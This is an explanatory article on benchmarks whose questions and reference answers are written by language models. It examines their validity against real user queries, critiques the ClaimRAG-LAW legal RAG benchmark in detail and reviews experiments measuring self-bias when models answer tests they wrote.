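# Benchmark questions written by AI models, and what they can show without real user queries

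## How a language model writes a benchmark, and what validity means

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems, made up of a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the results. Because every system faces the same tasks, researchers can compare systems, and developers can see whether a change to their system helped. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They treat a benchmark as a task plus a metric that together stand in for a phenomenon nobody can measure directly. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the stored one.

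Of the benchmarks reviewed, all from 2024 or earlier, 43.3 percent included tasks that researchers had written by hand, and 31.2 percent included tasks written by a language model. When the tasks are questions, the model usually writes the answer key too. The conclusions that a score on such a test can support depend on how the model wrote the questions and what the score is for.

### From a document to a test

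The usual procedure starts from a document, which gives the model a source for correct answers. Suppose a builder wants to test an assistant on data-protection law. She selects a passage from a regulation. In this invented example, the passage requires a company to answer a request for a copy of personal data within one month, but allows two further months for a complex request if the company tells the person about the extension within the first month. She gives the passage to a language model and asks for a question that the passage answers, along with the answer. The model returns the question "How long may a company take to answer a complex request for a copy of personal data?" and the answer "Three months in total, if it announces the extension within the first month."

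The model doing this job is the question writer, and the question it writes is a synthetic question. The stored answer is the reference answer, which the builder will use to mark every system she tests. She repeats this step for hundreds of passages, runs a program to remove bad question-answer pairs, has a person check some or all of the rest, and then gives the systems the questions. The instruction affects which kinds of questions the model writes. A model told to write questions that a passage answers will seldom write a false-premise question, which is one that assumes something untrue.

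Working pipelines are more elaborate at each step. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool that gives the question writer a summary of the whole document along with the passage, so that a table or an isolated clause still makes sense. Several models write questions from the same passage, and each must quote the words that support its answer. A program compares these quotations with the passage and keeps only question-answer pairs whose average match exceeds 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the models often write similar questions, another program groups near-identical ones, keeps one from each group and can weight it by the group's size. These weights reflect how often models write questions about a point and use no data on how often people ask about it.

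The quotation filter establishes only that the quoted words are in the passage, and a genuine quotation can still fail to support the answer. Human checks therefore matter, but builders differ a good deal in how much checking they do. Shashidhar and colleagues had twenty annotators judge whether 2,000 questions were clear, made sense and were answered by the source, with three annotators per question. About 85 percent passed, so roughly one question in seven was defective despite having survived the automatic filters. The rate varied with the model that wrote the questions. OpenAI's o3 mini reached 96 percent but tended towards routine questions, while Qwen2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote questions with a far wider range, but a somewhat smaller share of them were valid.

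Fensore, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?*, had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 5,872 questions, and two people checked 110 of them, under 2 percent. The checkers found 98 percent of the reference answers acceptable, but when they tried to identify the fine-grained type of question the model had been told to write, they matched the intended category or its parent only 29 percent of the time. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, had one legal expert review all 317 of their pairs, so we can't tell how often a second expert would have disagreed. In neither check were the annotators asked whether anyone would want to ask the question.

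### RAG systems, judges and the three jobs a model can do

Many synthetic benchmarks test retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems. In these systems, a program called a retriever searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question, and a language model, called the answering model, uses them to write a reply. RAG is appealing because the model can draw on documents it never saw in training, and a reader can check the reply against them. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) uses a system that cuts documents into overlapping chunks of 1,000 words, searches for chunks close in meaning to the question, and places up to five of them in the answering model's instructions.

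Synthetic questions suit this kind of system because the builder knows which passage each question came from. She can score the retriever separately, for instance by Hit@5, the share of questions for which the right source appears among the first five results.

Scoring the written reply is harder. "Ninety days or so, but only if they warn you early" shares hardly a word with the reference answer above, and a lawyer might or might not accept it. Exact matching, which Bean and colleagues found in 81.3 percent of benchmarks, does not work here. Builders can count overlapping words or ask another language model, called a judge, to score the reply. Some judges compare the reply with the reference answer. Others need no reference answer and check, for example, whether the retrieved passages support the reply (faithfulness) or whether the reply addresses the question (answer relevance). *ragR* (2026),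 which presents a software package for building and testing RAG systems, includes both among its four judge-scored measures.

A language model can write the questions, answer them, or judge the answers, and a builder can give one model two of these jobs. Van Elburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the questions and also included it among the five answering models they compared. GPT-4o mini was another of the five and also judged the answers. A model may gain an advantage when it wrote the questions or reference answers, or when it scores its own answers, an effect known as self-bias.

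### Where questions come from

Questions can also come from experts and users. For the same invented rule, a data-protection lawyer asked to write a test item might offer, "Does the one-month period run from receipt of the request, or from the moment the company has confirmed who sent it?" A customer with a problem might type, "asked my old gym for my data 5 weeks ago, nothing back." The lawyer's question goes beyond the passage. The customer doesn't mention a rule or a deadline, or say whether the gym sent a notice of extension, which the right reply depends on.

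The lawyer's item is an expert-written question, which a person wrote to test something. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) includes a set of questions written by legal experts. The customer's message is a real user query, because the customer wanted the answer. Some question sets don't fit neatly into either type. Van Elburg and colleagues took real queries from the records of an assistant used inside a software company, but an expert first removed those that seemed irrelevant or not sensible. Kucia and Gawlik (*Beyond Benchmark Scores*, 2026) were building a chatbot for a faculty of the Warsaw University of Technology. They surveyed students for questions they had recently needed answered, and got 322 from 89 students. These are close to real queries, though people may word a question less carefully in a survey than when they are stuck.

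Builders still have good reasons to use a model, starting with price. Shashidhar and colleagues spent less than $15 on computing to recreate seven subject tests from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, and each test took under five minutes. Many organisations also run RAG systems over private documents that no public test covers, and experts' time is expensive. Van Elburg and colleagues could obtain only 94 questions with checked answers for one company collection and 99 for another.

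Older benchmarks can also stop distinguishing between the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are near the highest any model has reached and so close together that the differences could be noise. By their index, 29 of 60 well-known benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. A new synthetic benchmark avoids this problem for a while, and if its source documents are recent enough, the answers cannot have been in any model's training data. It is not known whether synthetic benchmarks stay unsaturated as they age, because the fully synthetic ones in the sample had low saturation but were also new.

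Finally, real user queries may not be available. A system has no users before it launches. Afterwards, as Kucia and Gawlik point out, operators rarely publish their logs with the relevant source marked for each query, and without that mark a query cannot be used to score a retriever. All of these reasons make synthetic questions convenient, but none of them is evidence that the questions resemble what users ask.

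### Three uses of one score

Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Of the papers they reviewed, 53.4 percent offered evidence of construct validity. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) adopt the view that validity belongs to the interpretation or use of a score rather than to the test alone. On this view, the same benchmark, including a synthetic one, can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another.

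Builders commonly use benchmark scores for three purposes. A builder may care about the absolute score, for example if she considers 90 percent correct good enough to release an assistant. She may care only about the ranking, because she has to choose the best of four systems, whatever its score. Or she may want to predict how a system will do with real users. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) uses the technical term "predictive criterion validity" for a benchmark's ability to make this prediction.

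Models can keep the same ranking on a new version of a benchmark even when their scores change. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the example of ImageNet, a test of image recognition, for which Recht and colleagues collected new pictures by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models did 11 to 14 percent worse on the new pictures, but their order stayed the same. Models also scored lower on the synthetic copies of MMLU than on the original, so a model's percentage on one test is of little use for predicting its percentage on the other. Yet Shashidhar and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation between the two tests, based on seven averaged data points. Across the 56 individual pairings of a model with a subject, the rank correlation was only 0.30, so the copies would be a poor guide to which model is better at astronomy.

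Kucia and Gawlik's chatbot scored lower on students' questions than on synthetic ones in all three retriever setups they compared. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote the 1,851 synthetic questions from the faculty's web pages and documents. Hit@5 was between 0.82 and 0.90 on those questions, but between 0.53 and 0.55 on the 165 from students. A hybrid of keyword search and search by meaning did best on the synthetic set, at 0.896. On the students' questions it scored 0.527, against 0.545 for search by meaning alone in the same database. Kucia and Gawlik call this an inverted ranking, which is a bit strong, since the gap amounts to three questions. But the hybrid had certainly lost its lead, and it took 1.7 times as long per query. They give the convincing explanation that keyword search benefits from long questions. The students' questions, one of which was just "Timetable?", averaged 6.8 words,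 compared with 15.7 for the synthetic ones.

The scores on student questions also leave out part of the difference. Kucia and Gawlik could compute them only for the 165 questions that some page in the collection answered. The other 157, or 49 percent, called for live data or personal details, or were too vague to match to a page. The right response to those is to ask for clarification, decline, or refer the student to a person. The synthetic set doesn't test this, because every question in it was built to have an answer. A larger synthetic set would not have helped, because more questions from the same question writer only make the estimate of performance on that writer's questions more precise. When Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 synthetic questions, the hybrid's score never fell below 0.824.

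The student set has its own weakness, which was disclosed. So many students ask about the same few pages that a program that always returned the five most requested pages, whatever the question, would score 0.545, the same as the best retriever. Results on real queries are the right thing to predict, but they still need interpretation.

A benchmark with realistic content can still fail to predict how well a model works in practice, because the results also depend on the people using it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports a randomised study with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) identified relevant conditions in 94.9 percent of cases when given the scenarios directly. Participants who used those models to work through the same scenarios identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5 percent of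 cases, no better than a control group that could use any source. Neither standard medical benchmarks nor simulated patients predicted this result. A list of real users' opening questions would probably have missed it too, because the problem arose in the conversation between person and model.

### Measuring whether two rankings agree

Researchers often use Kendall's tau to measure how closely a synthetic benchmark and a human one agree on a ranking of systems. For every pair of systems, they check whether both benchmarks put the same one ahead. If there are no ties, tau is the number of pairs on which the benchmarks agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for exactly reversed ones.

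Take four systems, A, B, C and D, which make six pairs: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Suppose the human benchmark ranks them A, B, C, D and the synthetic one A, C, B, D. Only the pair BC has changed places. Five pairs agree and one disagrees, so

τ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67.

With four systems, swapping one pair of neighbours in the ranking lowers tau from 1 to 0.67, and swapping a second pair lowers it to 0.33. Four of the 24 possible orders give a tau of 0.67 or more, so a benchmark that ranked the systems at random would score that high by chance one time in six. Van Elburg and colleagues compared four retriever set-ups in one experiment and five answering models in another, and ran no significance tests because there were so few systems.

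Tau also doesn't reflect where in the ranking a swap occurs or how far apart the two systems scored. Swapping the top two systems lowers tau as much as swapping the bottom two, though only the first swap would change which system a builder buys. Swapping two systems that differ by only three questions out of 165, like Kucia and Gawlik's retrievers, still counts as a full reversal.

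## ClaimRAG-LAW: a legal benchmark written by GPT-4 and used to test GPT-4

ClaimRAG-LAW is a benchmark for legal RAG systems, and GPT-4 wrote all of its questions and reference answers. Das and colleagues posted it in May 2026 and revised their paper that August. Of its 317 question-answer pairs, 149 are in English and concern the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and 168 are in French and concern Luxembourg's civil code. Das and colleagues used the benchmark to compare eight RAG systems, two of which used a GPT-4 model to generate answers, so the results might show whether a model does better on a test that its own family wrote.

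### How GPT-4 wrote the pairs and a lawyer checked them

A program first split each law into passages of about 1,300 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For each passage and each category of question, GPT-4 checked whether the text contained enough explicit information for a question of that kind. If so, it wrote one question, an answer "fully and explicitly supported by the text", and a rationale showing how the answer followed from the text. Otherwise, the pipeline skipped the category. The prompts, which Das and colleagues print in an appendix, cast the model as an expert in interpreting statutes, define the category and specify the language. They don't describe who might ask the question or why.

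This step produced 165 pairs. For another 204, GPT-4 received 70 to 75 consecutive passages at once and had to write a question that no single passage could answer. Das and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero for factual questions. They used 0.7 for false-premise questions because they wanted GPT-4 to depart from the correct law.

An independent legal expert with a doctorate in law, fluent in both languages, then reviewed every pair. The expert judged whether each question made sense and was understandable, corrected its category where necessary, and marked the answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect. "Partially correct" meant the substance was right but the language was faulty or unnatural. The work, including checks of several hundred extracted claims, took 55 hours over two months.

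Das and colleagues do not state how many questions the expert rejected. GPT-4 wrote 369 pairs and the benchmark contains 317, so 52 pairs (14 percent) were dropped, presumably at this review. The expert accepted the answers as correct in 152 of the 165 single-passage pairs. Das and colleagues once describe the benchmark as having 394 questions, which matches neither total. The safer figure is 317, because their breakdown by category adds up to it.

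### What the benchmark contains

Das and colleagues took their four categories from an earlier test of American legal research tools. General legal research questions ask for an explanation or interpretation of a rule. Factual recall questions ask for a detail that anyone can look up, such as a date or a citation. Jurisdiction- or time-specific questions depend on where or when a law applies. The fourth category is false-premise questions.

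| Question category | GDPR (English) | Civil code (French) | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 131 | 137 | 268 | 84.5% |
| Factual recall | 9 | 24 | 33 | 10.4% |
| False premise | 8 | 5 | 13 | 4.1% |
| Jurisdiction- or time-specific | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.9% |
| All | 149 | 168 | 317 | |

Each question also has a persona, the type of user it suits. One persona, the civil officer, is a public official who knows some law but is not a specialist.

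| Persona | GDPR (English) | Civil code (French) | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen | 20 | 35 | 55 | 17.4% |
| Civil officer | 77 | 29 | 106 | 33.4% |
| Legal expert | 52 | 104 | 156 | 49.2% |

The legal expert assigned personas to the questions after GPT-4 had written them, by judging who would be likely to ask each one. GPT-4 wrote even the 55 citizen questions in the role of a statutory specialist. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* gives the example of a citizen question about the minimum age at which a child's consent to data processing is valid under the GDPR. A parent might well want to know that, but would be less likely to name the regulation or talk about "processing".

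### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A legal answer often runs to several sentences and can include a wrong deadline among correct statements. Das and colleagues therefore scored each factual statement separately, using the method that Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *RAGChecker*. The method relies on another tool, *RefChecker* (2024). Its extractor, a language model, breaks a text into claims, each with a subject, a predicate and an object. Its checker then compares each claim with a reference text and labels it as entailed (the reference supports it), contradicted, or neutral (the reference neither supports nor contradicts it).

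Precision is the share of claims in a system's answer that the reference answer supports. Recall is the share of claims in the reference answer that the system's answer supports. F1 combines them in a way that punishes a low value on either:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For the invented rule about requests for personal data, the reference answer contains two claims: a company may take three months in total over a complex request, and it must announce the extension within the first month. Suppose a system's answer contains both claims and adds two more, that the ordinary limit is one month and that the person must apply in writing. Its recall is 2/2, or 100 percent. Its precision is 2/4, or 50 percent, and its F1 is 67 percent.

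The claim about the ordinary limit is true and the passage supports it, but the system made up the claim about applying in writing. Both lower precision equally, because neither is in the reference answer. If the system had left out the claim about the ordinary limit, its F1 would have risen to 80 percent.

RAGChecker has further measures that separate unmatched claims by whether any retrieved chunk supports them. If none does, the claim counts as a hallucination. If one does, the claim counts towards "noise sensitivity", on the theory that the answering model picked up something irrelevant along with the useful material. Ru and colleagues state that this assumes the reference answer is "complete and correct". If the reference answer is correct but brief, a system loses marks for including law that the question writer left out.

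Ru and colleagues checked their method by having two annotators compare 280 pairs of answers. The method's scores for overall quality had a correlation of 0.62 with the annotators' preferences. The best rival measure had a correlation of 0.48, and the two annotators' correlation with each other was 0.70. The method's result is respectable, but none of the ten subject areas was law.

### Results for the eight systems

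Each system paired one of two retrievers with one of four answering models. BM25, a long-established method, ranks chunks by the words they share with the question. E5-Mistral, which Das and colleagues shorten to E5, uses a language model to search by meaning. The answering models were GPT-4, GPT-5, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. Newer models have since replaced all four. Each model received the ten highest-ranked 600-token chunks. The table's figures are percentages.

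| System | English precision | English recall | English F1 | French precision | French recall | French F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama | 45.0 | 62.1 | 48.2 | 43.6 | 45.5 | 38.3 |
| BM25 + Mixtral | 49.1 | 68.6 | 52.2 | 48.2 | 52.9 | 44.8 |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 54.3 | 77.7 | 60.9 | 65.6 | 82.7 | 70.3 |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 49.6 | 78.2 | 56.8 | 66.4 | 84.2 | 69.9 |
| E5 + Llama | 47.8 | 61.4 | 50.0 | 52.6 | 64.5 | 52.8 |
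| E5 + Mixtral | 49.0 | 56.0 | 47.9 | 64.5 | 66.0 | 61.4 |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 59.8 | 63.2 | 58.3 | 69.7 | 66.6 | 64.9 |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 59.5 | 69.0 | 60.7 | 64.5 | 72.5 | 65.0 |

These scores are averages over questions, so the F1 in each row does not exactly match the F1 calculated from that row's average precision and recall.

The GPT models beat the two open models with either retriever and in both languages. Das and colleagues judge E5 with GPT-4 the best system overall, even though BM25 with GPT-4 has a higher F1 in both languages. They put precision first because, in law, a false statement can do more harm than a missing one. The principle is sensible, but precision here does not measure false statements. With BM25 in English, GPT-5 had lower precision than GPT-4 but made fewer unsupported claims. Of GPT-5's claims, 47.5 percent were absent from the reference answer but supported by a relevant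 chunk of the GDPR, and only 1.5 percent were hallucinated. For GPT-4, the figures were 40.6 and 2.9 percent.

Das and colleagues add that their result confirms that of Ru and colleagues, who also found that E5 with GPT-4 performed best. But the two results are not fully independent, because Ru and colleagues had used GPT-4 to expand short human answers into long reference answers for six of their ten subject areas. If GPT-4 scores higher when tested against its own writing, its scores could have been raised in both studies.

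### Did GPT-4 gain from having written the test?

The name "GPT-4" covers more than one model here. The question writer was gpt-4-0613, a version from June 2023, though a different model probably wrote the multi-passage questions. Das and colleagues describe a model that could read 128,000 tokens at once, and OpenAI first offered that capacity with GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. The answering model is listed as GPT-4 in the tables but as GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in the description of the set-up. The questions were therefore probably written and answered by different models in the GPT-4 family.

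Das and colleagues also don't name the model that extracted and checked claims when they scored the eight systems. Ru and colleagues had used Llama 3 70B for this, but Das and colleagues used gpt-4-0613 when they tested RefChecker on its own. If they kept gpt-4-0613 for the scoring, the model that wrote the reference answers also checked whether other models' answers matched them.

GPT-5 is newer and generally stronger than GPT-4, but it did not consistently score higher. With BM25, GPT-4 led in English by 60.9 to 56.8, and the two were nearly level in French, with GPT-4 at 70.3 and GPT-5 at 69.9. With E5, GPT-5 led in English by 60.7 to 58.3, and the two were again nearly level in French, with GPT-5 at 65.0 and GPT-4 at 64.9. Das and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may benefit from "generation bias", their term for self-bias. Such a bias could explain why GPT-4 kept pace with its successor, but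 these scores are not enough to establish it.

An alternative explanation is that GPT-5 writes longer answers. This is an inference from the published numbers, and Das and colleagues did not test it. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, the same three researchers reanalysed the stored answers and reported the average number of claims per answer.

| Retriever and language | Claims per answer, GPT-4 | Claims per answer, GPT-5 | Precision, GPT-4 | Precision, GPT-5 |
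|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, English | 13.5 | 17.9 | 54.3 | 49.6 |
| BM25, French | 6.9 | 7.5 | 65.6 | 66.4 |
| E5, English | 6.9 | 9.5 | 59.8 | 59.5 |
| E5, French | 4.3 | 6.2 | 69.7 | 64.5 |

The reference answers are much shorter than GPT-5's longest replies. RefChecker extracted 520 claims from 63 of the English reference answers, or about eight each. If an answer made 18 claims and only eight matched reference claims, its precision would be 44 percent even if all 18 were true. Answer length could explain the precision results in three of the four rows. Precision fell in the two where GPT-5 wrote much more and barely changed in the one where it wrote slightly more. Length doesn't explain the result for E5 in English, where GPT-5's answers were over a third longer and just as precise.

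The effects of length and self-bias can also overlap. When GPT-4 writes the reference answers, every model is judged against the amount of detail GPT-4 tends to include, and GPT-4o may tend to include a similar amount. But short reference answers written by a lawyer would also have penalised GPT-5. Separating the two effects would require reference answers of the same length from a different writer.

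If GPT-4 did favour models from its own family, one likely cause is the material it added to the reference answers from outside the passages. A related model might add the same material and get credit for it. When the legal expert compared claims from the accepted reference answers with their source passages, 228 of 838 were neutral, meaning that the passage neither supported nor contradicted them. Among the English claims, a third were neutral. GPT-4 evidently did not keep to its instruction that the text should fully support the answer.

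RAGChecker's "self-knowledge" measure should pick this up. It is the share of claims that match the reference answer although no retrieved chunk supports them. GPT-4 had no consistent advantage over GPT-5 on this measure. With BM25, GPT-4 scored higher, at 4.7 against 1.6 percent in English and 1.5 against 0.7 percent in French. With E5, GPT-5 scored higher, at 8.6 against 7.9 percent in English and 3.7 against 2.7 percent in French.

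A more basic problem with the comparison is that the answering models may not have received the same passages. RAGChecker scores a retriever by claim recall, the share of the reference answer's claims that the retrieved chunks support. The answering model doesn't affect this score, so systems with the same retriever should get the same figure. In Ru and colleagues' results, all four BM25 systems have a claim recall of 74.0 percent. In ClaimRAG-LAW, BM25 on the French civil code has a claim recall of about 65 percent in the systems with Llama and Mixtral but over 90 percent in those with GPT-4 and GPT-5. Either the answering models received different chunks, or the checker judged the same chunks differently from one run to the next. Das and colleagues don't explain the difference. Part of the GPT models' large French lead with BM25 may therefore come from better passages.

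The same thing happens on a smaller scale between GPT-4 and GPT-5. With BM25 in English, claim recall is 82.2 percent for GPT-4's system and 86.1 percent for GPT-5's, while the share of retrieved chunks that were relevant is 76.8 percent for GPT-4's and 70.3 percent for GPT-5's. Both measures should be the same for the two systems, but they differ by 3.9 and 6.5 points, and GPT-4's lead in F1 is only 4.1 points. Das and colleagues ran each system once and give no confidence intervals.

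We therefore can't tell from these results whether writing the questions gave GPT-4 an advantage. GPT-4 wrote the questions for both retrievers, so a fixed advantage from writing them would not explain why it led with one retriever and trailed with the other. But it may still have had an advantage, since GPT-5 might have won all four comparisons on questions from another writer. Measuring self-bias requires keeping the passages and systems fixed and changing only the question writer.

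### How reliable the claim checker is on legal text

Das and colleagues also tested RefChecker. The legal expert reviewed the claims it had extracted from the 152 accepted single-passage answers and labelled each valid claim as entailed by the law, contradicted by it or neutral. Das and colleagues then had RefChecker label the same valid claims and compared its labels with the expert's. The F1 scores here measure agreement with the expert on each label.

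| Expert's label | English claims | English F1 | French claims | French F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 295 | 78.6% | 284 | 85.7% |
| Neutral | 151 | 70.1% | 77 | 57.5% |
| Contradicted | 7 | 4.4% | 24 | 28.1% |

RefChecker was very poor at detecting contradictions. The precision and recall behind the 4.4 percent imply that, in English, it labelled about 38 claims as contradicted, but only one of them was, and it missed six other contradictions. In French it found eight of 24 contradictions and raised 25 false alarms. These estimates are rough because there were so few real contradictions, especially in English, but dozens of false alarms are a problem regardless.

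Some of the disagreement may not come from errors by RefChecker. According to the appendix, the expert compared each claim with the passage GPT-4 had used to write the answer, while RefChecker received the chunks a retriever had fetched, which may have contained more or less of the law.

The weakness with contradictions hardly affects the main results, because precision and recall depend only on whether a text entails a claim. It matters more for the stricter hallucination rates in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, which count only contradicted claims. More worrying for the main results, RefChecker recognised only 73.4 percent of the English claims that the expert considered entailed. If it is equally strict when it compares answers with reference answers, it rejects many correct claims, and a model whose wording resembles the question writer's may score higher.

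About one in sixty of the claims RefChecker extracted was invalid, or about one in seven, depending on which total is right. Das and colleagues report that 98 percent of 461 English claims and 98.7 percent of 390 French claims were valid, which makes 851 claims in all. Elsewhere they report 968 extracted claims, of which 838, or 86.6 percent, were valid. The number of valid claims is almost the same either way, but the higher percentages leave out 117 claims.

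### The limits that Das and colleagues state

Das and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may benefit from its own questions and that some categories are too small for firm conclusions. False-premise questions make up 5.4 percent of the English set and 3.0 percent of the French. Thirteen questions are too few to tell eight systems apart, and a system that failed all of them would lose only about four points from its average. In their follow-up, the researchers left the three jurisdiction- or time-specific questions out of the analysis by category.

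ClaimRAG-LAW also acknowledges that it relied on a single legal expert, whose labels suggest that a second opinion would have been useful. The expert judged that 31 claims contradicted the law, but those claims came from reference answers the same expert had accepted as correct. Extracting the claims from the answers may have caused some of these conflicts, since a rule can become false when an "if" or "unless" condition is dropped. Others may be mistakes in the reference answers.

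The last limitation stated in the paper is that synthetic questions may not capture the diversity and complexity of real legal queries. Nothing in how ClaimRAG-LAW was built would have corrected for this. GPT-4 generated all the questions from the text of the law alone, and none came from citizens or officials. The expert corrected categories and judged who might ask each question, but did not write any. The follow-up added 142 questions from a legal expert, but none from users.

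## Two experiments on models tested with questions they wrote

GPT-4 alone wrote the legal benchmark's questions, but two later experiments measured self-bias by comparing tests written by several models. In *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), seven models wrote tests and answered one another's questions. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from Google, three models wrote texts, translated them and judged the translations. In both experiments, models usually did better on their own tests, though partly for different reasons. Tests of newer models have mostly found smaller effects.

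### Seven models take one another's tests

The seven models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B. Newer models have since replaced all of them. Each model wrote 50 multiple-choice questions, with reference answers, for each sub-topic in mathematics and language understanding. All seven then answered all the questions the models had written, along with two established human-annotated tests, MATH (competition problems) and MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU).

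A high score on a model's own test proves little by itself, because the questions may be easy for every model. Yuan and colleagues therefore divide a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test, and compare the result with the same ratio on the human test:

relative score = model's score / average score of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on its own test − relative score on the human test

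Suppose a hypothetical model scores 0.80 on the test it wrote, where the reference models average 0.64. Its relative score is 0.80/0.64 = 1.25. On the human test it scores 0.66 and the reference models average 0.60, so its relative score is 0.66/0.60 = 1.10. Its self-bias is 1.25 − 1.10 = 0.15. The model is better than average on both tests, but its lead is larger on the one it wrote. With the same 10 percent lead it had on the human test, it would have scored about 0.70 on its own test, so writing the test added nearly ten points to its score.

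In the experiment, self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On a test where the reference models average 60 percent, that is about 6 and 3.5 percentage points. A bias of that size would not make a weak model look like the best of the seven, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two models of similar ability.

### Why wrong reference answers matter most

A model might do well on its own test because the questions use its phrasing, because they cover topics it handles well, or because it repeats the mistakes in its own answer key. Yuan and colleagues tried to measure each cause separately. To test the effect of style, they had a model reword the human questions and kept the human reference answers. For topic, they kept the model's questions but had another party reword and answer them. For wrong answers, they kept the human questions and had the model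 write the reference answers.

| | Mathematics | Share | Language understanding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong reference answers | 0.0921 | 67% | 0.0545 | 80% |
| Choice of topic | 0.0247 | 18% | 0.0077 | 11% |
| Style | 0.0205 | 15% | 0.0061 | 9% |
| Self-bias measured as a whole | 0.1032 | | 0.0575 | |

Each share is a percentage of the sum of the three causes' effects. In mathematics that sum is 0.137, a third more than the self-bias the causes are meant to explain, so either the causes overlap or each looks larger when isolated. It is safe to conclude that wrong reference answers were the main cause, but not that they produced exactly 67 percent of the effect.

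A wrong answer key distorts a comparison by rewarding the question writer for repeating its mistakes and penalising a rival for answering correctly. Suppose a model writes 100 questions and gets 12 of the reference answers wrong. It and a rival each answer 80 of the other 88 correctly. On the 12 with wrong reference answers, the question writer repeats its mistake nine times, which earns nine marks, and answers correctly three times, which earns none. The rival answers eight of the 12 correctly and makes four mistakes that don't match the key, so it earns no marks. The recorded scores are 89 for the question writer and 80 for the rival, but with a correct key they would have been 83 and 88.

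Yuan and colleagues also prove that models gain, on average, when they supply the key themselves. Suppose there are T models, and on a given question model i gives answer y with probability p_i(y). If a model writes the key and later answers the question independently, the chance that the two match is the sum of p_i(y)² over all possible answers. If model j wrote the key, the chance is the sum of p_i(y) × p_j(y). Subtracting the average match with a key by a model drawn at random from the group, which may be the same model, from the average match with a model's own key gives

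(1 / 2T²) × Σ (p_i(y) − p_j(y))²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of models and all answers. Squares can't be negative, so the difference is never below zero, and it is zero only if all the models answer alike. For example, let one model answer A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent, and another answer A 30 percent and B 70 percent. The first agrees with its own key 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²) and the second with its own key 58 percent of the time, but each agrees with the other's key only 38 percent of the time.

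The proof does not depend on which answer is correct, so a key can favour the model that wrote it just because the two agree. But the result holds on average, and a single model may not score higher on its own key. For example, a model that answers A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent of the time matches its own key 52 percent of the time. If a rival always answers A, the model would match the rival's key 60 percent of the time.

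### What stood in for people

Yuan and colleagues could not afford human annotators for every combination of models and tests, so they used OpenAI's o3-mini instead. It reworded and answered the synthetic questions for the estimate of topic bias. It also checked the reference answers and judged 87.7 percent of them correct, ranging from 81.9 percent for Qwen-Plus to 92.7 percent for QwQ-32B. Any mistake that o3-mini shares with the other models would go unnoticed, and two of the seven were also OpenAI models. The estimate for wrong reference answers is more reliable because it uses human questions that already had human answers.

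Some models did worse on almost every synthetic test than their scores on the human test would suggest. Yuan and colleagues suspected contamination, meaning that these models had seen the human test in training. A statistical check flagged QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B in both mathematics and language understanding, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in language understanding only. The check predicts a model's score on the human test from its scores on synthetic tests, so a model could be flagged because of some other difference between the two kinds of test.

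If a model's training data included the human test, its relative score there is too high, and subtracting that score makes its self-bias look too small. The other models' self-bias looks too large, because the contaminated models raise the average. Contamination therefore makes the figures for individual models unreliable, but it doesn't change the averages of 0.103 and 0.058, because the seven models were also the reference group and their relative scores on the human test must average exactly 1.

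### A remedy based on mixing question writers

The remedy, also called Silencer, uses several question writers and has four steps.

1. Each model lists features that questions could have, such as a topic or a number of reasoning steps. It then merges all the models' lists into a plan for its own test.
2. A model picked at random from the group rewords each question without changing its meaning.
3. All the models answer each question. The question writer reads their answers and reasoning, and then decides whether to change its reference answer.
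4. A program combines the tests. It starts by giving them equal weight and works out each model's average score. It then gives more weight to the tests whose scores correlate best with those averages, and repeats the calculation until the weights settle. The weights determine how many questions each test contributes.

The builder has no human test, so the fourth step uses the pooled result instead, on the assumption that a biased test will disagree with it.

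Yuan and colleagues added commonsense reasoning as a third subject and tried the remedy on all three, using two methods of writing questions. Average self-bias fell from 0.113 to about 0.01. The correlation between models' scores on the synthetic and human tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833, where 1 would mean that the two sets of scores lie on a straight line. Possible contamination makes the change in correlation harder to interpret, because even a perfectly fair synthetic test would disagree with a human test that some models had memorised.

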